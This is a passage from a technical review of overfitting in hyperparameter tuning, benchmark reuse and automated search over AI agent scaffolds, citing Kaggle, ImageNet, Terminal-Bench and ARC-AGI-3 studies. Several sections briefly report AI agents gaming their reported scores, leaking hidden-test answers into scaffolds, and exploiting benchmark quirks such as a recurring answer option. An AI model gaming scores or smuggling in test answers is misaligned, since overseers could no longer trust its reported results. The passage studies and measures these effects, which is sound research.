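Schneider and colleagues reanalysed published records from seven large studies, most of which used random search. They excluded the 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent improved on the starting test score by more than 0.001, because their formula would then divide by almost zero. Of the remaining runs, about 60% had no overtuning, 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain, and 10% had severe overtuning, meaning they ended with a worse test score than they started with. The excluded runs include those in which the first candidate was the best and every later choice scored worse on the test data, so the share of all searches that ended worse than they began could be higher or lower than 10%.

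Overtuning also varied a lot between studies. One had almost none, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs and was severe in over 15%.

Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 runs of 500 trials each to find out what made overtuning more likely. The odds of overtuning were 47% lower with 5,000 examples than with 500, and 38% lower with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation than with a single held-out fifth of the data. The odds were five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Longer searches overtuned more often, although the increase levelled off after about three-quarters of the trials.

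Guided search did not clearly make overtuning worse. In a comparison limited to 250 trials, two Bayesian optimizers overtuned slightly more often than random search but lost less performance when they did, and one of them found significantly better settings. However, these optimizers received only one number per trial.

Setting aside more data for the final choice can also make the final model worse, because it leaves less data for tuning. Schneider and colleagues cite experiments by Lévesque on 118 datasets in which this happened. This gives some support for letting a scaffold search use every task, but it doesn't justify reporting the score on those tasks as if they were new.

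### Rebuilt test sets

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, were good places to look for overfitting because researchers had tuned models on their public test images for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original instructions for collecting and labelling. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

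If overfitting had caused the drop, recent models should have lost the most, because their developers had benefited from more years of tuning on the old images. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The relationship on CIFAR-10 was close to a straight line,

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7\%,$$

and the slope on ImageNet was 1.11. A slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old images was worth more than a point on the new ones. For example, the best CIFAR-10 model beat an older network called VGG by 5.4 points on the old test set (98.4% to 93.0%) and by 10.6 on the new one (95.5% to 84.9%). The ranking of the models hardly changed.

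Accuracy probably fell on the new images simply because they were harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test set, which differed in how readily human labellers had matched the images to their classes. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below that on the original set to 2.1 points above it. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found a statistical bias in how the main version was matched in difficulty to the original images. Correcting for it left only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

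Comparing slopes would not reveal inflation if reuse of the test set had raised every model's score by the same amount, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. After the correction by Engstrom and colleagues, such inflation could be a few points at most.

### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, offers a cleaner test. It normally splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part, so the two should be equally hard, apart from chance. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition, but the private scores decide the winner. A public score higher than the private one would therefore suggest overfitting.

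Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Across the 34 competitions that used accuracy, most average gaps between the two scores were within 2 points of zero and were about as often negative as positive. Even among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest accuracy competitions, the typical gap was no more than about 1 point. In one competition with 35,247 submissions, public and private accuracies were almost identical.

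Five competitions had larger gaps. One had a split that was not properly random, and one had test data from only seven people. The other three had a public set of 90 examples or private sets of 100 and 209. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers. That is reasonable for their question, because a small test set produces large gaps by chance even when nobody overfits. In at least two of the five, the gap also narrowed among the very best submissions, where overfitting should have widened it. But a test set of about 100 examples is normal for an agent benchmark, so their reassuring conclusion doesn't extend to scaffold search. They suggest using at least 10,000 test examples as protection.

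### Why the findings differ

The size of the held-out set explains most of the difference in inflation. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) compares choosing the best of 30 random hyperparameter settings on a validation set with choosing it directly on the test set, across 36,000 trained models. Choosing on the test set raised test accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a language task with only 4,076 examples in total. Both methods chose the same model in almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs but only about an eighth of the MRPC runs.

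The model rankings barely changed, and Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers can tune on the test set if they disclose it. Their evidence supports this only for comparisons in which every method gets the same small random search. They note that a search that learns from earlier results could overfit more.

The formula for the expected maximum also shows how much test set size matters. If 35,000 equally good submissions had independent errors and were each 70% accurate on 249,000 examples, the top score would be only about 0.4 points too high. For 50 scaffolds on 89 tasks, the same formula gave between 6 and 11 points.

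Inflation shrinks further when the candidates are similar, because they get lucky and unlucky on the same examples. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. But the size of the test set mattered more here too. With 50,000 images, the standard guarantee keeps measured accuracy within 1 point of true accuracy for about 257,000 models, provided that nobody adapts them to the results. Taking similarity into account multiplies that number of models by four.

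Scaffolds that run the same model are also similar, but random variation between runs limits how much that similarity helps. In the earlier example with 89 tasks, even two runs of the same scaffold would agree on only 86% of the tasks.

The third factor is feedback. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents improve machine learning models on eight datasets, most with validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples. The agents saw only a score for each model. A fresh agent that received a 32-token summary of the winning strategy, but not the validation data or the code, could largely match the original result. A summary that short can contain little information about quirks of the validation set. Agents that were told only whether each model beat the previous best did just as well as agents that saw exact scores.

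More detailed feedback creates more opportunities to overfit. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) simulated an attack on four language-model benchmarks, each made up of several subjects. The attacker submitted thousands of random rules for choosing between two models, then combined them by majority vote. Seeing only new record scores, the attacker ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. The share rose to 95% when the attacker also saw subject-by-subject results for every submission that no earlier one had clearly beaten. This weakens Blum and Hardt's explanation that benchmarks survive because people respond only to clear improvements. The paper leaves open how often ordinary development would lead to this kind of overfitting.

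### The conditions in scaffold search

| Condition | ImageNet and the large Kaggle competitions | Typical scaffold search |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples | About 50 to 100 tasks |
| Second run of the same candidate | Normally the same score | Often a score several points different |
| Candidates | Up to 35,000 | 6 to 109 |
| Feedback | One score per submission | Often the full log of every attempt |

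Scaffold search's only advantage in limiting inflation is that it tries fewer candidates, and this helps little because inflation grows so slowly with the number tried. In *HERO* (2026), a study of program generation, Meta-Harness ran 4 to 11 rounds of three candidates each, and its meta-agent diagnosed failures on 50 or 100 examples.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. Pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. The paper warns that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

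AI agents that enter machine learning competitions seem to suffer more from choosing on held-out data than Kaggle's human participants did. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past Kaggle competitions, in which agents search for a good model using a validation score. Choosing the final entry by its test score instead would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes this gap to agents gaming the scores they report and to the use of the same validation set to guide the search and choose the final entry. The gap overstates the harm from choosing by validation score, because an entry chosen for its test score also benefits from luck on the test set.

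One response is to give the search less feedback. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes that a self-improving agent should learn only whether the evaluation accepted each new version. This could make scaffold search less effective, since Lee and colleagues found that their search lost most of its advantage without the logs. VERSE's three-way split is a better compromise because it restricts feedback only on the selection and test tasks.

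### Choosing on scores and leaking answers

Choosing a scaffold by its score transfers little information about the tasks. Choosing one of 50 finished scaffolds transfers at most $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits, less than six pass-or-fail results can carry. That limit does not apply when the test answers themselves leak. When Fregonara and colleagues also trained their models on the test answers as a check, every model scored 100% on the image benchmarks and at least 98.9% on the language tasks. One small CIFAR-10 network scored 92.3% with settings chosen on validation data, 92.5% with settings chosen on the test set, and 100% after training on the answers.

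Bertran and colleagues found a similar jump when they gave AI agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce them from a short summary. Developers could test a winning scaffold the same way, by having a new agent rebuild it from a one-sentence description.

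Larger benchmarks and repeated runs reduce the inflation from choosing by score, but they don't help against leakage, because a scaffold that contains the answers passes every time. A meta-agent that reads logs can cause either problem. If a log includes the error message from a hidden test, it may reveal the expected output, which the meta-agent can write into the next scaffold without opening an answer file. *HERO* prevented leakage of the final evaluation in its Meta-Harness runs by keeping the evaluation examples and their reference answers out of the search. It still chose the winner on the same pool of examples that had guided the search, so only the winner's score on the separate evaluation examples is free of selection bias.

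## Scaffold search against simple baselines at equal budgets

Separate test tasks let a developer trust the selected scaffold's score, but a simpler method might have done just as well. AutoML researchers checked for this by giving random search the same budget. Several groups have now run equal-budget comparisons for scaffolds, testing search against independent drafts of a scaffold and against the original scaffold with more attempts at each task.

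### Fifty independent drafts

Gideoni and colleagues compared ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program that evolves code with language models, against independently drafted scaffolds. Each method designed a scaffold for GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to answer questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with up to ten model calls per question. Each method chose its scaffold using the 30 questions from 2024, with three attempts at each. The researchers then tested the chosen scaffolds on the 30 questions from 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended.

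Evaluating one scaffold in such a search typically costs $1 to $10, and writing it costs almost nothing by comparison, so Gideoni and colleagues measured the budget in scaffolds evaluated. The budget was 50 for random sampling, about 60 for ShinkaEvolve and up to 90 for ADAS. They also ran majority voting, a hand-written scaffold that runs the model on the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

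The scaffolds from all three automated methods, including random sampling, lost more than 10% in accuracy between 2024 and 2025. Majority voting lost about 5%, probably because the 2025 questions were harder. Luck in selection can explain the rest of the automated methods' loss. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a five-vote scaffold's score to 0.5 points would take more than 60 attempts at each question. With three attempts, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points, and the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about 5 points better than it is.

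When they ran the chosen scaffolds ten times instead of three, the 2024 scores fell, and random sampling, which had seemed the best of the three methods, was level with ShinkaEvolve. A single run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 probability of beating a run of the randomly sampled one. On the 2025 questions, all three automated methods had done worse than majority voting.

Choosing more carefully fixed much of this. In a two-stage evaluation, every scaffold gets a short first evaluation, and only the top fifth or so get many more attempts. This uses about half the budget of giving every scaffold the longer evaluation. On the random samples, this method picked a scaffold that beat every other searched one and did about as well as ten-vote majority voting. So a careful search over dozens of scaffolds matched a design a programmer could write in a few lines. The two-stage evaluation was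 not tried on ShinkaEvolve's scaffolds, which might have improved just as much.

They also recommend ranking the finalists by the probability of dominance, the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of each rival, because averages can mislead. Suppose one scaffold always scores 20%, and another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but usually loses. This is a good reason to use the probability of dominance when the scaffold will be run only once, but someone who will use it on thousands of questions should still prefer the higher average.

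The comparison is weakened by the methods' use of different models to write scaffolds. Random sampling used Gemini 2.5 Pro, ShinkaEvolve used a mixture of three models, and ADAS used the older GPT-4o. However, ADAS did worse when Gideoni and colleagues tried it with Gemini.

The paper makes similar comparisons in three other domains, adding a second baseline that shows the model a few programs from the previous round, chosen at random regardless of quality. On nine problems about mathematical bounds, with $20 for each method, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the second baseline did so on six. Ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit compared the baselines with AIDE, a program built for such competitions. The second baseline did better than AIDE in six, but independent sampling did so in only two. On ten hard optimisation problems with 50 programs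 per method, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. The paper concludes that at least one simple baseline was competitive in every domain, which is true but gives the baselines two chances to succeed. Independent sampling clearly lost in the competitions, where programs rarely run at the first attempt.

### The value of earlier scores

Search is supposed to beat independent drafts because the meta-agent learns from earlier candidates. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou tested the effect of this learning by running three versions of an ADAS-style search for 30 rounds each. The meta-agent saw every earlier design and its score in the first version (as in ADAS), only the seven hand-written starting designs in the second, and the seven best designs so far in the third. The second version amounts to independent drafts. The designs used GPT-3.5 to answer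 questions from four datasets.

Averaged over the four test sets and three runs, the best starting design scored 49.0, the ADAS version 52.2, the independent drafts 55.9 and the version with the seven best designs 55.2. The meta-agent therefore did worse when it was shown all previous designs than when it was shown no new ones. Most of this difference came from mathematics, where independent drafts scored 51.8 and ADAS 41.2. Selecting the best designs beat independent drafts only on the questions that guided the search, and by an average of just 0.3 points, although El and colleagues conclude that it is an improvement.

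The strongest evidence that feedback does help comes from Luo and colleagues. They ran ShinkaEvolve and a similar program, AdaEvolve, on four benchmarks of reading, fact-checking and instruction-following, with 80 proposals and three runs per setting. In some runs they withheld all scores during the search, then either took the last working scaffold or chose one by successive halving, which tests every candidate on a few tasks and then tests only the leaders on more. Their own method, EvalAlloc, scores most candidates on a fifth of the search tasks and finishes with successive halving.

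| Scores during the search | Final choice | ShinkaEvolve | AdaEvolve | Evaluations used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Last working scaffold | 50.4 | 59.1 | 0% |
| None | Successive halving | 67.8 | 64.0 | 22–23% |
| All search tasks | Framework's own rule | 69.7 | 70.9 | 84–99% |
| EvalAlloc | Successive halving | 70.8 | 72.3 | 44–46% |

With ShinkaEvolve, careful selection from a blind search scored 2 points below full feedback, using about a quarter of the evaluations. With AdaEvolve, it scored 7 points below, but 5 of those points came from one benchmark on which the three runs differed widely. Feedback probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. A blind search is also a weaker baseline than independent drafts, because the program keeps modifying earlier scaffolds without information about which ones are good.

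Neither ADAS nor the versions that El and colleagues built give the meta-agent the logs of failed runs. Lee and colleagues' search provided these logs and clearly beat random search, but it used more computation. Independent drafts therefore seem to perform about as well as searches guided by scores alone, but there is much less evidence about how they compare with searches that also use logs.

### More attempts on Terminal-Bench

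Someone with a fixed set of tasks to solve can also skip scaffold design and spend the money on more attempts. Wang and colleagues made this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each method got five attempts per task, and they averaged the results over two runs. There were four methods:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
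- Sequential refinement makes five attempts in turn, each starting from a summary of the previous one.
- Shared scaffold search tries all 89 tasks once with the current scaffold, rewrites it and repeats for five rounds.
- Task-specific scaffold search, which they call "harness scaling", rewrites the scaffold between attempts at a single task.

All four began with the same minimal scaffold, and in both searches the model that attempted the tasks also served as the meta-agent.

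Each method ran twice, once with the benchmark's own tests and once without. Without the tests, parallel sampling relies on the model to judge its five attempts, and the other methods keep their last attempt or last scaffold. With the tests, parallel sampling, sequential refinement and task-specific search can return any attempt that passed. Shared search instead uses the test results to choose its highest-scoring scaffold, then makes a new attempt with it.

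| Method (average of three models) | No tests | Tests, pass@1 | Tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Shared scaffold search | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Task-specific scaffold search | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, shared search ended 0.8 points below the scaffold it started from. That difference is well within the noise, but on GPT-5.4 the score fell from 75.3 to 69.7. Parallel sampling improved all three models. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that in competitive programming, independent attempts balanced accuracy and cost better than agents that work step by step.

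With tests, parallel sampling's 12-point lead at pass@1 (82.0 to 69.7) is weak evidence about the scaffolds, because parallel sampling gets five attempts at each task and shared search gets one with its chosen scaffold. The benchmark's tests pick the winner from the five, so parallel sampling's "pass@1" is the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts. Pass@5 is a fairer comparison because it gives both methods five attempts and the tests, and there the lead is 3 points. That lead comes entirely from GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 74.1 with parallel sampling and 64.6 with shared search. Shared search was ahead on GPT-5.4, 89.3 to 87.1, and 1.6 points behind on Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 mini also had to rewrite its own scaffold, a job most developers give to a stronger model.

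The methods also differ in what they produce. Parallel sampling with tests yields solutions to 89 tasks that already have tests, whereas a search yields a scaffold that can be used later on tasks without them. Wang and colleagues have shown that making more attempts is the better choice if the only goal is to solve these 89 tasks. To find out whether the scaffold is worth having, they needed tasks that the search had not seen.

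### Separate search and test tasks

The search, selection and test tasks were kept separate in this experiment. Shared search guided by tests produced a scaffold that averaged 63.2 on the 34 test tasks, the same as the starting scaffold. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to severe overfitting, but their other results suggest a simpler explanation, that the search found very little. The chosen scaffold beat the starting one by only 2.1 points at pass@1, even on tasks that had guided the search. The edits from shared search are sensible general rules and don't look like memorised answers. The meta-agent told the model to produce its output early, added reminders when time was running short, and blocked the model from finishing while files were missing. With these edits, the model still failed the same hard tasks.

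In task-specific search, the meta-agent memorised details of individual tasks. For one task it noted which version of Coq, a proof assistant, to install, and for another how to count the tokens in a dataset. Such notes help only with further attempts at the same task. Wang and colleagues add that a competent agent could often rediscover these facts within one attempt.

A flat result on 34 tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the share of uncertain tasks is the same as in the earlier 89-task example, rerun noise alone gives the average difference over three models and two runs a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a real gain of 5 points could have gone unnoticed. With 10 selection tasks, the choice among the five scaffolds was close to random.

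The search method was AHE. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) reported that it raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 69.7% to 77.0%. AHE stores prompts, tools, memory and other parts of the scaffold as separate files. For each edit, the meta-agent predicts which tasks will start to pass and which might break, and the loop reverses edits that don't work. In the published run, the meta-agent's predictions of repaired tasks were correct about a third of the time, five times better than guessing, but it predicted only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke. An edit can therefore break as many tasks as it repairs without the meta-agent predicting it, which may partly explain the flat results.

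Wang and colleagues switched off one component of AHE, the "explore agent". It runs once at the start, for up to an hour, reads about ten web sources and the framework's source code, and writes a few reusable skills for the search to build on. They say it fetches scaffolds that other people have already tuned to the benchmark, which would mix borrowed designs with those the loop discovers. Lin and colleagues describe its material more mildly, as public references on coding agents. Removing the agent was right for testing whether feedback improves scaffolds, but the flat result therefore applies to the feedback loop and not to AHE as published. Nobody has reported how much of the original 7.3-point gain came from the borrowed material.

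The published run was also larger, with ten rounds and two attempts per task in each round. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments with ten rounds on Opus 4.6, and shared search still did not help on the test tasks (63.3 before, 63.0 after). Task-specific search with tests scored slightly higher than parallel sampling, 90.5 to 88.7, but the difference was within the noise. On another set of tasks, *Evo-Bench* (2026) found steady improvement when two other models could search for 48 hours and 20 rounds instead of 24 hours and 10. Five or ten rounds may therefore be too few to show what a search can do, although the extra hours might have helped as much if the models had used them for more attempts.

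### Spreading the cost of a search

A baseline's fair budget depends on how often someone will use the scaffold. Suppose a search makes 1,800 attempts at $1 each, about as many as the 1,780 in AHE's published run. Suppose also that the original scaffold solves 68% of new tasks in one attempt, and the searched one solves 71% at the same cost per attempt. The alternative is to keep the original scaffold and spend the $1,800 on extra attempts at the new tasks, with the model choosing among them.

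| Later tasks | Search cost per task | Attempts the baseline can afford | Original scaffold with those attempts | Searched scaffold, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | $20 | 21 | 74% | 71% |
| 450 | $4 | 5 | 72% | 71% |
| 1,800 | $1 | 2 | 70% | 71% |
| 18,000 | $0.10 | 1.1 | 68.2% | 71% |

The search is a waste of money for 90 tasks but a bargain for 18,000, where the same money would buy a second attempt at only one task in ten. Wang and colleagues' main comparison resembles the top rows, because every method spends its whole budget on the tasks that count toward the score. A company that runs a coding agent all day is closer to the bottom rows. But spreading the cost over more tasks helps only if the scaffold does better on new tasks. With a score of 63.2 both before and after the search, no amount of use would repay the cost.

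El and colleagues worked out the break-even point for their own searches. Let a search cost $C_0$, and let the old and new agents cost $c_0$ and $c_1$ per question and answer shares $a_0$ and $a_1$ correctly. After $n$ questions the new agent has cost $C_0 + nc_1$ and given $na_1$ correct answers. Setting its cost per correct answer equal to $c_0/a_0$ gives

$$n = \frac{C_0}{\dfrac{a_1}{a_0}c_0 - c_1}.$$

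If a $30 search raises accuracy from 50% to 60% and the original and new agents both cost 1 cent per question, the search pays for itself after 15,000 questions, when the total cost per correct answer falls to the original agent's 2 cents. If the new agent costs 1.2 cents or more per question, the search never pays for itself, because each correct answer costs at least 2 cents even without counting the search.

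In the experiments, the searched agents cost more per question than the hand-written ones. When the search drafted designs independently, its agents broke even at about 15,000 questions on reading comprehension and general knowledge, but never on mathematics or graduate-level science. Agents from the two versions of the search that learned from earlier designs did not break even at any number of questions.

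This measure, though, understates the value of search for someone with a fixed list of questions, because it assumes they can get more correct answers at the old price by asking more questions. If a correct answer is worth 10 cents, the extra 10 points are worth 1 cent per question, and the $30 search pays for itself after 3,000 questions. If running the scaffold costs 1.2 cents per question, that rises to 3,750.

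### Extra computation inside the winning scaffold

A searched scaffold can also hide a higher price per task, since the meta-agent is free to add model calls. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, estimated how much of each gain comes from this. They give the original scaffold as much computation per task as the winner uses, for example by running it several times and combining the answers. They also make a copy of the winner without the tricks that work only on that benchmark. If $S$ is the score on the search set, $H_0$ the original scaffold and $\hat H$ the winner, the gain splits into

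$$S(\hat H)-S(H_0) = \underbrace{S(\hat H)-S(\hat H^{\text{clean}})}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{S(H_0^{\text{scaled}})-S(H_0)}_{\text{extra computation}} + \underbrace{S(\hat H^{\text{clean}})-S(H_0^{\text{scaled}})}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The analysis covered 11 models, four benchmarks and three methods: Meta-Harness, AHE and SkillOpt, which edits only a document of instructions. In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%.

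The 14% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Thirteen of the 21 cases come from two that are easy to exploit. In one, a multiple-choice mathematics test, the same odd answer option appeared in 21 of the 35 search questions and was correct every time. All three methods found it. By contrast, on CREATE, which rewards long and varied lists of answers, the original scaffold with matched computation recovered 49%, 75% and 100% of the three significant gains. One winning scaffold on CREATE made 20 model calls for each item.

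Scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified did best, with the remainder making up 94% to 100% of the gain in four of the five significant cases. One useful change added a warning when an edit failed to change the file. But Ding and colleagues call the remainder an upper limit on real improvement, and with 48 search tasks it also includes the winning scaffold's luck on those tasks. In two cases where the remainder was 100% of the gain, the winning scaffold did worse than the original on new tasks.

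### Games with unfamiliar rules

Wang and colleagues found that task-specific scaffold search did much better than sequential refinement on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Both methods started from a stripped-down version of VISTA, a scaffold built for these games, with its memory switched off. In the search condition, the agent could write notes, instructions and small programs for itself while it played. Each run could use up to 2,000 game actions.

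| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8, RHAE | GPT-5.6 Terra, RHAE |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scaffold | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Agent may rewrite its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Agent may rewrite memory, tools and instructions | 77.5 | 38.2 |

These are gains of about 80% for both models. Each game seems to have been run only once, but chance is an unlikely explanation. With Opus 4.8, the full version beat the fixed scaffold in 19 games and lost in four. If the two were equally good, a result this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the split was 18 to six, which would occur about 2% of the time.

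In TR87, the player has to match small symbols. GPT-5.6 Terra with memory alone misread their size, tried combinations blindly and was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. With the full version, it wrote one program to read each symbol's pixels and another to compare symbols under rotation and reflection, and it finished the game in 256 actions. Opus 4.8 could win LP85, a sliding puzzle, with either version, but writing a search program for the last level cut its actions there from 133 to 20.

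EdgeBench, the second test, has tasks in which the agent writes a program that plays a full-scale computer game such as NetHack. Each method had 12 hours, including any time spent editing the scaffold. Search raised the average score over five games from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, gains of 13.3% and 8.5%. It did worse in three of the ten pairings of game and model. The GPT-5.4 runs also show that search can make up the time spent on editing within a single task. Search was behind by 8 points on average after two hours, had drawn level after four, and was ahead by 4 points at the end.

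The games experiments favor search more than the Terminal-Bench ones do. Both methods keep their best score, so a rewrite that makes things worse wastes time but doesn't lower the score. Wang and colleagues did not run parallel sampling, which had beaten sequential refinement on Terminal-Bench in two of the three columns. On ARC-AGI-3, the equal budget covers only game actions, not the agent's work on its notes and tools or the reasoning around that work. Opus 4.8 used or edited its notes and tools 169 times per game with the full version, compared with 24 times when it had only memory. Part of the gain may simply come from letting the agent write and run code. A fixed scaffold with an ordinary programming tool would have tested that.

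They also don't claim that the results transfer between games. Each game gets its own notes and tools, and a program that reads TR87's symbols doesn't help in LP85. The right comparison on Terminal-Bench is therefore with task-specific search rather than shared search. Task-specific search roughly tied with the simple baselines there.

Wang and colleagues suggest three conditions for search to pay off: room for improvement, unfamiliar rules and detailed feedback. Room for improvement can't be enough by itself, because GPT-5.4 mini had the most room of the three models on Terminal-Bench, yet shared search with tests available raised its score by only 0.5 points. Unfamiliar rules seem important to me because they determine whether a note is worth keeping. A model has read a great deal about standard software, so a saved note about installing it adds little, but it can learn how an ARC-AGI-3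 game works only by playing. Detailed feedback then lets the model check whether the note is true. In a game every move shows a result, whereas Terminal-Bench returns only a pass or a fail after a long attempt. The three conditions always occurred together in these experiments, so nobody knows yet which of them are necessary.

People designed the scaffold, which lets the model write and run its own tools. Only that design carried over from game to game, and each game began with the same prompt and an empty toolbox. Under the earlier definition of latent capability, a scaffold that rewrites itself during a task counts as one scaffold, so 77.5 is a legitimate measurement of Opus 4.8 on these 25 games. But VISTA's developers had reported results on the same public games, so a run on games that nobody had used for design would be better evidence of what the model can do with unfamiliar ones.

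## Do evolved scaffolds work on unseen tasks?

Wang and colleagues' shared search produced no gain on 34 unseen Terminal-Bench tasks, and their large gains on ARC-AGI-3 came from notes and tools that a model wrote for the game it was playing. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) instead had models write a general scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, revise it after seeing how it did on five games, and then use it on 20 games not used in the revisions.

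### Five games to learn from and twenty to test on

Each run starts from a folder that holds little more than the rules of the interface, a way to call the model and a price list. A model writes a complete scaffold using a fixed coding program called OpenCode, and the scaffold then uses the same model to play. Before the first scoring, the scaffold must run and make moves in two games, and the model can try up to ten times to repair it. The scaffold then plays the five guiding games. The model receives the scaffold's code, logs, scores and costs, and may rewrite anything or leave the scaffold alone. A second round of play and revision follows. Lehmann and Vahdati did three independent runs for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning setting, 27 in total, and scored all three versions from each run on all 25 games.

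After two revisions, the average RHAE score rose by 8.42 points on the five guiding games but by only 2.80 points on the 20 unseen ones. The 95% interval for the unseen games runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average gain could be zero or quite useful. The difference between the two gains, called the adaptation gap, is 5.62 points, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77.

Lucky selection cannot explain this gap, because each run produced only one final version and all 27 are counted. The revisions may have fitted the five games, or those games may have been easier to improve on. Lehmann and Vahdati's interval allows for differences between runs but treats the choice of games as fixed, and the gap depends heavily on that choice. One of the five games improved by 18.8 points, and leaving it out reduces the gap to 3.02 points. The average changes on the unseen games ranged from a loss of 15.0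 points to a gain of 20.4. With that much variation, the difference between five randomly chosen games and 20 others has a standard error of about 3.7 points. The five games clearly overstated the gain, but overfitting may not be the reason.

To measure rerun noise, Lehmann and Vahdati evaluated one finished scaffold ten times on the 20 unseen games. Its scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with a standard deviation of 3.99. The difference between two single evaluations would have a standard error of about 5.6 points, which is too large to judge most individual revisions. Averaging over 27 runs reduces this to about 1.1 points, but the interval for the average gain implies a total standard error of about 2.2. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from differences among the runs rather than rerun noise. In one run with GPT-5.6 Sol, the unseen score rose from 20.4 to 53.6. In another with the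 same model and a higher reasoning setting, it fell from 44.0 to 22.0.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting an average gain only if the gain was about 6.5 points or more. It would probably have missed a true gain of 4 points. More runs would make smaller gains easier to detect, but this experiment already cost over $18,000 at list prices.

The models were also instructed to use computation economically, and the average cost per unseen game fell from $10.30 to $7.57. The 2.80-point gain therefore came with about a quarter less spending, and might have been larger with an equal budget. In the Sol run that lost 22 points, the cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18.

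### Keeping the old version

All 54 revisions changed the scaffold, although the models were free to leave it unchanged. The smallest revision added or removed 84 lines of code.

Suppose a revision is equally likely to raise or lower the true score by 10 points. A developer who always adopts it gains nothing on average. One who could always tell which version was better would gain 5 points on average, by keeping the old version half the time. Real developers have to rely on noisy scores. If the noise is like that in Lehmann and Vahdati's reruns, a developer who compares the versions once on five games picks the wrong one almost one time in five, but still gains about 3 points on average.

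Lehmann and Vahdati tried such a rule on their finished runs, keeping whichever of the three versions scored highest on the five guiding games. The average gain on the unseen games rose from 2.80 to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. The rule kept the original scaffold in nine runs and reduced the number of runs that ended with a lower unseen score from 12 to 5. Choosing by unseen score, which no developer could do, would have given a gain of 6.13 points. Scores on the guiding games were therefore useful for choosing which version to keep, even though the revisions may have overfitted those games.

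The rule of keeping the top scorer was proposed after the results on the unseen games were known, so it needs a new test. However, it is about the simplest rule possible, which leaves little room for cherry-picking, and most scaffold searches already use it. The 2.80-point gain therefore measures how well models revise scaffolds when nobody checks the revisions, and the 4.53-point gain is a better guide to what a very short search would achieve.

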